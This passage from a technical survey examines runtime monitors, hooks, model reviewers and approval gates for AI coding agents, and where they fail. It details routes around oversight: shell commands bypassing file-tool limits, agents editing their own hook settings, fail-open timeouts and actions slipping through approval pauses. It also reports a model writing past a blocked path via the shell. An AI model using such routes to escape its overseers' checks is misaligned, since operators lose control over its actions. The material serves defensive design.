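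Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor sees every action as it happens. When reports of actions arrive late or not at all, supervisory control theory is more useful. This branch of control engineering deals with systems that change in discrete steps under a supervisor that can disable some of those steps. Ramadge and Wonham, who founded the theory, survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* and include computer operating systems among the systems it covers.

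Suppose the gateway detects reads through a log that can lag by two seconds. The agent reads the file and sends a message one second later, and the gateway lets the message through because the log does not yet show the read. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews a result that covers this situation. Roughly, if a policy forbids a controllable action because of an event not yet reported to the supervisor, it must also forbid that action in every other situation consistent with the reports so far. The coding agent's policy fails this test because it forbids a send after an unreported read but permits the same send if there has been no read.

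The gateway can still enforce the policy by delaying messages. If every read is reported within two seconds, the gateway can store each message on arrival, wait two seconds and then check whether a read came before it. This requires reliable times for both events and a stored copy that the agent cannot alter. The agent may read more data during the wait, but the stored message cannot contain any of it, so the policy should refer to when the agent submits a message rather than when the gateway sends it.

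The method also depends on a known maximum delay. Zhu and colleagues say it is common to assume one and to treat any report that exceeds it as lost. *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) also assumes that reports arrive in order and that only a limited number in a row can be lost. A busy logging system may not meet any of these assumptions. It is simpler to make each read wait until its report has reached the gateway, as in the first situation, which requires only the power to delay a read, not to refuse it.

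Separate monitors for reads and sends cannot enforce a rule against sending after a read unless they exchange information. Schneider notes that several monitors running side by side enforce the combination of their individual policies. But a monitor that sees only reads cannot distinguish "send, read" from "read, send", and neither can one that sees only sends, so no combination of their policies can permit the first trace and forbid the second.

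In the last situation, the gateway controls every send but never learns about reads. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, state the basic theorem for such cases. A supervisor that permits exactly the compliant behaviour exists if and only if the policy is controllable and observable. A policy is controllable if no action outside the supervisor's control can turn a compliant trace into a violation, which is close to Basin and colleagues' condition. A policy is observable if, whenever two compliant histories look identical to the supervisor, any controllable action permitted after one is also permitted after the other, provided the action is possible there. Tong and Cai credit this definition to Lin and Wonham.

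The coding agent's policy fails this test because the gateway cannot distinguish histories that include a read from those that don't. Better control over mail cannot fix this, so the gateway can enforce the policy only by blocking all mail from the start.

Even a little information about the agent's other actions lets the gateway block less. If a hook alerts the gateway when the agent is about to run its first shell command, and the agent has no other way to open the file, the gateway can allow all mail until then. When the gateway can observe only some actions, there may be no single least restrictive policy. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) defines a stricter version of observability under which one always exists.

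The monitor therefore has to control every action that can complete a violation and see in time every action that changes what is allowed. For the coding agent, sends can complete a violation and reads can change what is allowed. The monitor can ignore all other actions, but the policy still needs complete mediation of sends, because a single uncontrolled route is enough to lose the guarantee.

Detecting violations is easier than preventing them, as Basin and colleagues note, but it also suffers when records are incomplete. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete record as complete may miss violations or report false ones. If the record shows a gap followed by a send, the monitor should conclude that a violation may have occurred. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses ways of estimating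 how likely a violation is. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, check as much of a policy as the log allows and keep the remainder for when more of the log arrives. For the coding agent, the remainder might be whether a read took place before a certain message, and the agent will already have sent that message by the time the monitor can tell.

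### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with others that can drop individual actions, insert new ones or do both. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton. The paper requires that the monitor's output always comply with the policy and that compliant runs keep their meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any policy by never letting the program do anything.

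The extra powers do not help if the program can produce any sequence of actions and the monitor has to pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. All four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose a run violates a policy now but might comply later. The monitor has to change it in case the program stops there. If the program continues and the full run complies, the monitor has already altered a run it should have left alone.

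The monitor can do more if it can delay actions. In one example from the paper, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds back the payment until the customer takes the apples, then releases both actions together. If the customer takes apples without paying at once, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction. An agent monitor could similarly hold back a change to a shared repository until the tests pass.

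The later paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that may run forever. It proves that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. Under such a policy, an endless run complies exactly when it has infinitely many compliant beginnings, so the monitor repeatedly reaches a point where it can release everything it has held back. These policies include all safety properties and many rules about transactions, but not the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires. A program with several resources may eventually release each one yet always hold at least one, so there may be no point at which the trace so far complies.

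All this depends on the monitor being able to let the program continue as if an action had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where it cannot. A reply comes only after the message is actually sent, so the monitor cannot see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the message. A monitor that holds effects at a boundary, as Kairos does, can therefore hold them only until the agent needs an answer from outside.

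Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, account for such limits by dividing actions into four kinds. They use "controllable" more narrowly than Basin and colleagues do, only for actions that the monitor can both block and add.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
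| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | An extra delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

With this division, "no send after a read" is enforceable only if the monitor can block every action that might violate it. Khoury and Hallé also proved that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of policies it can enforce, though it may not enlarge the set. For example, if the coding agent has two uncontrolled ways to send, closing one still leaves the policy unenforceable. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the policy that permits everything.

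A monitor that can insert actions can enforce some deadlines. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built EnfGuard, a monitor that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to the system's actions. Such a monitor could satisfy the delivery policy by making the delivery itself just before the deadline, if it has something to deliver.

A monitor might also insert an action to stop the agent from sending data through a channel the monitor doesn't control. When it sees a read, it could cut the agent's network connection before the agent sends anything. Tong and Cai study supervisors that can force actions, and in their model a forced action pre-empts all others, including those the supervisor cannot disable. On a real computer, the script may send its data before the connection closes, just as some attacks did their damage before AgentSentinel could kill the process. The guarantee holds only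 if the read has to wait until the connection is closed.

### Why information-flow policies are out of reach

The operator of the coding agent does not want a message to reveal the keys, but probably has no objection to one that says all tests passed. A rule against revealing the keys is an information-flow policy, which restricts what outsiders can infer from what they observe. No monitor that evaluates one trace at a time can enforce this policy exactly.

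Suppose a key ends in 0 or 1, and an agent ends its summary with "Thanks" or "Regards". A harmless agent chooses the ending at random, so all four combinations can occur and the ending gives no information about the key. A leaking agent writes "Thanks" when the key ends in 0 and "Regards" when it ends in 1, which lets anyone who knows the rule work out the last digit. Every trace the leaking agent produces could also have come from the harmless one. A monitor that looks only at the current trace must therefore either let the leaking agent through or stop the harmless agent as well.

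Schneider's first condition rules out such policies, because whether a run leaks information depends on what would have happened in other runs. Halting a program can even create a leak. If a monitor stopped the harmless agent whenever the ending and the key did not match, the remaining messages would reveal the digit. A safety property cannot be broken this way, because removing some of a program's possible runs never makes the others violate it. Monitors that can suppress and insert actions face the same difficulty because, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, they still see only individual runs.

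A monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "no send after a read". This works because an agent cannot put into a message what it has not yet read, but it also blocks harmless messages, including the test summary that the user asked for. A filter that blocks any message containing the text of a key would let the summary through. This is also a safety property, and a monitor that controls every send can enforce it. However, the filter would miss a key that the agent had encoded or paraphrased, a weakness that Rushby's censor also had.

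Methods that analyse a program's code before it runs can account for all its possible runs, which is why Schneider excluded them from the class of monitors. An operator might be able to analyse the reporting script this way, but it would be much harder to analyse the language model that decides which script to run and what to write in the summary.

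## Hooks that run inside the agent program

The harness receives every tool call before the tool runs, so it is a natural place for a monitor. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor let operators attach hooks there. A blocking hook can be a script of a few lines, and operators can install it without changing the operating system or the network.

### How a blocking hook works

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gives the example of a hook that stops the agent from deleting whole directories. It works in five steps:

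1. The model asks to run a shell command that would delete a build directory and everything in it.
2. Claude Code looks for hooks that apply to this call. The operator has registered this one for shell commands that delete files, so a command that runs the tests would not trigger it.
3. Claude Code starts the hook's script and sends it the details of the call, including the name of the tool and the full command.
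4. The script recognises the dangerous form of the command and replies with a denial and a reason.
5. Claude Code cancels the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

If the script finds no problem, it ends without a reply. The call still goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission rules and may need the user's consent. Hooks can also approve a call, refer it to the user or change its arguments. When hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other answers. The other three products work in much the same way. Gemini CLI, for example, waits for the hook to finish before it continues, according to Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks*.

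A script can also reply through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. In all four products, 2 means "block". In Claude Code, most other nonzero codes mean that the hook itself has failed, and the action normally goes ahead. These include 1, the usual Unix code for failure, so a programmer who follows that convention may write a hook that detects violations but doesn't block them. Anthropic warns against this mistake.

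Hooks that change arguments can bring back the gap between check and use that defeated the system-call monitors. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews calls that would otherwise need the user's approval. It reviews the arguments the model wrote, and a hook may then replace them. Claude Code can deny such a call and let the model submit the changed version for review. If the model repeats that version exactly, Claude Code ignores any further changes by the hook, so the command that runs is the one the classifier reviewed.

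### Which actions reach the hook

Claude Code runs its hooks before nearly every tool call, including calls to tools on outside servers, which agents reach through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The hooks also run inside subagents, the additional agents it starts for parts of a task, so handing work to a subagent does not avoid them.

Some actions involve no tool call. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with an @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents directly, and no tool hook runs. If the coding agent's user mentioned the secrets file this way, a hook on file reads would not run. The operator can prevent this with a permission rule that denies reads of the file, or by turning off automatic insertion.

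Other products leave larger gaps. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Hooks* calls the hook that runs before a tool "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. At that time the hook covered file edits, MCP tools and simple shell calls, but missed all web searches and some calls made through a newer shell mechanism.

According to Cursor's *Hooks*, agents in Cursor's cloud sometimes begin in a read-only environment where hooks do not run. The agent cannot change files there, but it can read them, and the coding agent's policy depends on what the agent has read. If it opened the secrets file during those early turns, a hook that started later would have no record of this and would let the agent send mail.

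Operators often narrow a hook further by matching the text of a command. One of Cursor's examples runs a hook only if a shell command contains the name of one of three common network programs. The coding agent's reporting script opens its own connection to the mail server, so the command that starts the script would not match. Anthropic describes its filter for shell commands as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm denials. When Claude Code cannot determine which commands will run, it calls the hook anyway, which is safer.

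Claude Code also has a hook that runs when chosen files change, whichever program changed them. It covers more ways of changing a file, including scripts and even programs outside the agent, but it runs only after the change and cannot block it.

### What happens when a hook fails

If a hook crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable, the harness must either let the action through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Most hooks fail open by default.

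The security company Nightfall sells a program that checks agents' prompts and tool calls on employees' computers. If the program does not respond within 15 seconds, its hooks let the action proceed, according to Nightfall's *Hooks vs. Open Telemetry*. The exceptions are two hooks for Cursor, one for prompts and one for tool calls, which block the action instead. During an outage, the same tool call can therefore be blocked in Cursor but allowed in another agent.

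Google's *Hooks reference* and the other vendors' documentation give these defaults:

| Hook | Default time limit | Failures that let the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 minutes for most hooks | A timeout, a crash, a missing script or an invalid reply |
| Codex CLI (May 2026) | 10 minutes | A reply that uses an unsupported option |
| Gemini CLI | 1 minute | An exit code other than 0 or 2 |
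| Cursor | Platform default | A timeout, a crash or an invalid reply |
| Nightfall | 15 seconds | No answer from Nightfall's program, except in two Cursor hooks |

Failing open is a serious weakness for a security rule, though it makes sense for a hook that tidies up code, and it keeps programmers working when a company's policy server is down. If an operator mistypes the path to a hook's script in Claude Code, the script never runs and every call skips the check. The only sign is an error notice in the session. In many installations, the hook also runs on the same computer as the agent, so a heavy test run could delay the hook's answer past the time limit.

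A monitor can guarantee the coding agent's policy only if it controls every send, and it loses that control whenever a hook fails open. Claude Code and Cursor each have a setting that makes hooks fail closed. Claude Code's setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and works for hooks that run a command or contact a web server. Hooks that developers write with Anthropic's software development kit already block a tool call if they time out.

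Failing closed helps only if the harness calls the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that an August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line program for Windows ignored all of the user's personal hooks. The user had set them to fail closed, but the agent still read files in the protected directory. When the user ran the hook's command by hand with a matching request, it correctly returned a denial. If this account is right, the program never reached the code that handles failures. An operator should therefore test each new installation with a harmless action that the hook must refuse, and repeat the test after every update.

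### Tests of three coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Several tested where each product enforces its own limits, and others tested how reliably the products stop tasks and whether they trust transcripts that the agent can edit.

Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions for all three products, and Li and colleagues repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the results from the state of the container because an agent's own report might be wrong.

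Even when something happened in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often it happens extends down to 57%, so the researchers say only that they saw no exceptions.

The first experiment involved writing a file outside the workspace, the directory in which the agent is supposed to work. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked this even in bypass mode, the most permissive of the three modes tested. It also blocked attempts that used relative paths or symbolic links. But a shell command could write to the same place. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell without any attack on the agent, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

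Claude Code and Codex CLI had no such check in their file tools. In the two stricter modes, Claude Code relied on approval prompts and Codex CLI on an operating-system sandbox. Li and colleagues write that a shell command bypasses all three protections, but their result is for bypass mode, where neither the prompts nor the sandbox seem to apply.

Their general conclusion that these products enforce limits in individual tools rather than on the whole process therefore fits Gemini CLI best. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox as a limit on what the agent can touch, typically the current workspace. Such a limit should apply to shell commands as well as file edits.

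The experiment tested built-in checks, not hooks. An operator could have registered one hook for both of Gemini CLI's tools, and the harness would have called it again before running the shell command. The hook could have refused a command that named the forbidden path, but if the command started a script that contained the path, the hook would have had to inspect the script too.

Network checks had a similar gap. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are about to contact, but in the scripted runs, a shell command reached an internal host under all three products without any such check. In runs with the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host every time, Gemini CLI's reached it only once, and Claude Code's never tried.

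Li and colleagues think the difference probably came from the products' instructions and tools, because the model was the same each time. Codex CLI, for instance, has no built-in fetch tool, so its agent used the shell. Claude Code's result isn't evidence that its barrier is better, since a scripted command got through there too.

A limit on the whole process would cover both the fetch tool and the shell. Codex runs with network access off by default. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, a network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

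### Models as reviewers

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model to approve or reject the agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested how each product handles a failure of this reviewer by simulating a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both products blocked the action in all ten cases, after one to three minutes of retries. Claude Code therefore blocks the action when the reviewer fails, but allows it when a hook fails unless the operator has changed the setting.

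The researchers also gave the reviewers harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's reviewer approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. It rejected the other, which involved a test file, as "irreversible local destruction". The rejection message told the agent that it could try another tool.

These results show that the reviewers fail safely and rarely obstruct harmless work, but not how well they catch harmful actions, because the researchers did not try to get any approved. The researchers also found that both reviewers read the text of the action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification, and the program stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. An agent could therefore try to influence the reviewer through the text of the action. A fixed script that compares a path with a list can't be persuaded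 this way, though it may fail to recognise the path.

### Why the study rates hooks as non-bypassable

Li and colleagues also used Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to rate common defences. They rated hooks non-bypassable, tamper-proof and partly verifiable. Yet in the same part of the paper, they write that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers.

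The two statements are compatible because the ratings apply to individual mechanisms, not whole systems. The main contrast is between hooks and rules in the model's prompt. A model may ignore an instruction to stay in a directory, or text on a web page may override it. A hook is ordinary code, and it is non-bypassable in the narrow sense that if the harness calls it before every use of the mail tool, nothing the model writes can make the harness skip the call.

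Anderson set a broader requirement, that the monitor compare every reference to a protected resource with the user's rights, whichever program made the reference. For the coding agent, the resource is the secrets file or the ability to send, and the mail tool is only one way to send. A script that contacts the mail server directly can still send the message, although it does not bypass the hook in the narrow sense, because the hook was never on that path. An operator who reads "non-bypassable" in such a table should ask which path the rating refers to.

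The tamper-proof rating should also be conditional on the agent being unable to edit the files that define its hooks. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in a stricter mode. The writes succeeded in all five runs for each of these combinations of agent and mode. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs then used the changed settings. But hooks are usually defined in such files, and both Anthropic and Cursor say their programs normally pick up changes to hooks automatically, so an agent with write access to the right file could probably remove the hook that restrains it.

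The remedy is to keep hooks where the agent cannot write. Claude Code lets administrators install managed hooks, which a user's own settings cannot disable, and Codex CLI and Cursor have similar arrangements. Codex CLI also stores a fingerprint of each ordinary hook's definition, and if the definition changes, it skips the hook until the user reviews it. This stops a tampered hook from running, but the original check does not run in the meantime either.

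The researchers consider hooks only partly verifiable, because their test is whether someone can check the policy in advance. A hook can be a few lines of code or a call to a language model, and only the code is likely to pass that test.

### An interception layer for many agent frameworks

Companies that build their own agents often use a software framework that has no hooks comparable to Claude Code's. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) presents a layer that adds a blocking check to 14 frameworks. The layer modifies the software library the agent uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library holds the call and sends it to a separate server for a decision.

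The server extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It compares this text with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as commands hidden in database queries, and then applies the operator's own rules. It can allow the call, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. The agent stays paused during the review, which has a five-minute time limit.

In tests, the layer blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually needs at least a second to produce a response, so users would hardly notice the delay.

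The speed is convincing, but the attack result is weaker evidence than it seems. Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from known techniques, mostly in the same categories as the patterns, and they acknowledge that new kinds of attack may get through. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, catching every one would be consistent with missing about 6% of attacks overall. The false alarms were all legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack, so an agent that works mainly with databases would probably trigger more of them.

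The layer does not cover calls made outside the modified library, despite the paper's subtitle, *No Tool Call Left Unchecked*. A separate server makes the decision, but code inside the agent's program has to request it, so the layer covers only what a hook would. The coding agent's reporting script would probably pass, because the command that starts it contains no suspicious text and the script sends its message without using the library.

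### What hooks can do better than lower-level monitors

Hooks receive actions in a form that a policy can easily use. A hook on the mail tool can receive a message's recipient and full text before encryption. For file operations, Claude Code gives the hook an absolute path, so the hook's check still works if the agent writes the same path another way. AgentBouncer, which checks system calls instead, had to rule on about 28,000 of them per task, many of them meaningless on their own.

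Hooks can also receive context. Cursor includes the agent's accompanying message, such as a note that it is installing dependencies. Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all give the hook the location of the session's transcript, if there is one. A hook could use the transcript to check whether a command follows from the user's request or from a web page the agent has just read. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every system to identify the source of a request, which is hard for a monitor that sees only system calls. But the agent writes much of this context, so it is less reliable evidence if the agent is deceptive.

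A third advantage is that the hook can return a reason when it refuses an action. Google says that the agent receives this reason as a tool error and can then respond or retry. In an example from Anthropic, a hook protects certain files, and the agent adjusts its approach after a refusal. A hook on the coding agent's mail tool could return a message saying that the agent has read the secrets file and should leave its summary in the workspace for the user to send.

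A hook can block a script before it starts. If the kernel instead stops the script halfway, the script gets only an error code, and Garfinkel found programs that handled such refusals dangerously. A hook can also replace a request with a safer one. In one of Cursor's examples, the hook changes a command that installs software packages into a stricter version.

An explanation may also help an agent get around the rule. Gemini CLI's model did this in four runs, though in the fifth it used the shell without a refusal. The operator can reduce this risk by having the hook suggest an acceptable alternative and by applying the rule to every tool that could produce the forbidden effect.

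Hooks can enforce a limited version of the coding agent's policy, in which the agent never uses the mail tool after using the file tool to read the secrets file. One hook records each such read, and another then blocks the mail tool. The first should save its record before it allows the read, because a harness may run several tool calls at once. Both should fail closed, and the record should be stored where the agent cannot change it. With those precautions, the hooks can guarantee the limited policy, but the agent can still read the file and send mail through the shell. To enforce the full policy, the operator has to remove the shell or put a monitor beneath it.

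## Whether pause, reject and cancel stop an agent's effects

A hook can refer a tool call to a human, and the call waits for an answer. Operators can also cancel a run or set a time limit for it. All three controls are monitors, and all seem to ensure that nothing happens while the agent is stopped.

Suppose the coding agent requests two tool calls at once, one to email its summary and one to run the reporting script. Only the email tool needs approval. While the operator reads the draft, the script runs and sends the team a message. The operator then rejects the draft, but the team has already received the script's message.

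### The promise in four clauses

Companies often build agents on open-source frameworks that come with these controls. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the controls work as operators would expect. The documentation of LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and the graph is the whole workflow. Khan turned the implied promise into four clauses about gated effects, meaning those the operator has placed under the control:

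- **Approval:** no gated effect of the run executes between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected effect never executes.
- **Resume:** each effect executes at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** after the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect of the run takes place.

An effect executes at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it. An email reaches its commit point when the tool hands it over for delivery. The agent may keep computing during a pause without violating any clause.

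The vendors never published these clauses as a specification, so Khan describes violations as a mismatch with what operators expect and lets the developers say which are bugs. None of the four clauses requires the human to ever make a decision. All four are safety properties, so a monitor that controls every gated effect can enforce them.

### Tests without a language model

Khan wrote a small program for each control in six frameworks. Ordinary functions replaced the model, and each effect was a new entry in a log, which showed when and how often the effect happened. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation. Because the tests use no model, they give the same result every time, but they cannot show how often a real agent would get into these situations.

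| Framework | Parallel action executes during a pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect follows cancellation | Effect follows timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No; refuses unsafe timeouts |
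| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the effect |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In CrewAI, human feedback comes only after a tool has run. The other five frameworks can pause for feedback beforehand, but all five let a parallel action execute during the pause.

### Why the controls fail

The parallel failure happens because an approval request suspends only its own branch of the workflow. The framework lets the other branches in the same step finish before it returns control to the program that could deliver a decision, so even an operator who answered instantly would be too late to stop them. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action executed in all 20 runs at each length.

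Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions execute during a pause. All 577 effects scheduled in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, did. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same path. An operator can therefore keep a LangGraph action from executing during the pause by routing every path to it through the approval.

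Both versions of LangGraph repeat effects on resume because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval, resuming it charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and do not redo it.

Cancellation fails when a tool runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the thread continues and completes its effect. When Khan tested Python tools that regularly hand control back to the framework, they did stop. In LangGraph.js, even tools of this kind continued, because JavaScript cannot interrupt them. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on the tool's code, which the operator may never see.

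Timeouts fail for much the same reason. The OpenAI framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. This is inconvenient, but it avoids misleading users into thinking the tool will stop when the time runs out.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed action so that long workflows can resume after a crash. Temporal prevented the repeated effects, but a parallel action still executed during the pause, and some cancelled or timed-out work still finished, though Temporal's documentation does not guarantee otherwise.

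### A stopped task that keeps running

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they used coding agents' own controls to stop a background task. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process continued in all five runs. Codex CLI stopped the task by sending an interrupt to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

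Li and colleagues trace the failure to the task's identifier, which refers to the shell that launched the command rather than the command's own process. Ending the shell can leave the command running. If the coding agent's operator stopped the reporting script this way, the script could still send its email, and the operator would have no reason to check. The researchers recommend using an identifier that covers a process and everything it starts, and having the harness verify that the stop worked.

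*enclawed* (2026) describes a gateway for AI assistants that stops an agent only at checkpoints between actions, because killing a thread partway through an action could leave data half changed. This is a reasonable choice, but an action that has already started will finish, so the operator should not treat the agent as stopped until it reaches a checkpoint.

### How often agents trigger the parallel failure

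The parallel failure can happen only when a model requests several actions in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. Among the runs in which a model requested the consequential action, GPT-4o requested it together with a lookup in 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

Three other models almost never did this when Khan reached them through a shared routing service. But they also did not combine two harmless lookups through that service, so the result is not evidence of caution. Through other routes, the rates were 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash. The rate depended heavily on the task, and Llama combined the calls in 90% of usable runs of a clean-up task.

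Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and used the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The consequential action executed during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model produced the combined plan.

That last result is largely due to the workflow's layout, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 failures therefore measure how often the models produced the plan. If the approval request had come before the action on the same branch, LangGraph should have held the action back, as it did in the random workflows.

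On more ordinary tasks, the problem mostly did not appear. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers. In 71 of these turns, a model requested an action that would need approval, and it never requested a lookup at the same time. But GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested such an action. This is more serious than combining a change with a lookup, because requiring approval for one change does not hold back the others.

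The models tended to act one step at a time, but the frameworks did not require this. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two changes. A malicious instruction planted in a support ticket also led GPT-4o to combine a refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs.

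Khan also collected 13 public reports of failures involving parallel approvals, resuming or cancellation. None describes an action that executed while someone was still deciding on another, although an operator might not notice when this happens. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates may not carry over to newer models, but the framework test results do not depend on the model.

### A gate outside the framework

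Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must reach before it happens. Each tool gets a wrapper of about 20 lines of Python, which sends the gate the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect and a note of whether the effect needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the effect.
2. If it has already released an effect with this run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
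3. If a human has rejected the effect, it refuses it again.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a human decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

The wrapper acts only after a release. The first rule applies to a thread that survives cancellation, the second to a repeated step, and the fourth only to parallel actions marked as needing approval. The gate holds individual effects and does not pause the run, so the coding agent's operator would have to mark both the reporting script and the mail tool as needing approval.

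A framework could also prevent the parallel failure by making all actions in a step wait for the approval, though this would be slower. It could instead include its own gate, but Khan prefers an external one because it works across frameworks and does not depend on each developer's fix.

The gate recognises a repeated effect only if its key stays the same. If the framework creates a new key for each attempt, the gate treats the second charge to the customer's card as a new effect and lets it through. Khan suggests naming the effect, for example by its order number, or computing the key from the tool call's arguments. The second method also ties an approval to one exact request. The gate doesn't receive the content of an email, so it can't check that the wrapper sends the version the human approved. Watson's attacks on system-call monitors exploited a similar weakness.

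The agent's permissions may change during a long wait for a human's answer. When a human approves an effect, SoundGate checks only that nobody has cancelled the run. A similar gate in *Faramesh* (2026) records the approval, then evaluates the action again under the current policy before authorising it. This is safer if, for example, an administrator has withdrawn the agent's access to the mailbox in the meantime.

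In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every kind of violation found in the six frameworks, and no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a set of τ-bench conversations, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, which no user would notice in conversations that took 30 to 40 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk so that it survives a crash, the typical delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, and one gate can handle about 12,000 requests per second. If the gate is down, the wrapper does not act.

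### What the proof covers

Khan used Verus to prove that a model of the gate satisfies the four clauses when requests arrive one at a time. For simultaneous requests, Khan used TLC to check about 75 million states of a model and found no violation. A separate proof extended the result to any number of runs and effects.

These results concern models of the program. To test whether they apply to the real code, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both the program and a model, and the two always matched. Another tool checked the real code under every possible ordering of two competing threads. This work uncovered two errors that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have released the same effect twice.

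The guarantee's four clauses hold if every effect waits for the gate's release. This condition is complete mediation, which Khan explicitly assumes. The proof doesn't cover a tool that a developer forgot to wrap. Khan provides a program that searches the code for such tools, but it can miss tools that the agent selects while running and tools hidden in other companies' software.

### How the kernel closes other routes

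The Linux kernel can enforce part of this condition in two ways. One method puts the tool's process in a separate network environment from which it can reach only the gate. The other attaches small programs to the kernel's network functions that refuse connections to every address except the gate's. Khan tested the first method with all five Python frameworks, and the kernel refused an unwrapped tool's connection each time, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of a silent effect.

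A tool confined this way cannot reach a mail server even after the gate releases its message. A component outside the confinement has to send the message, and the operator has to trust that component too.

Network rules do not cover three other channels:

- files that another program reads and acts on
- local communication between processes
- memory that processes share

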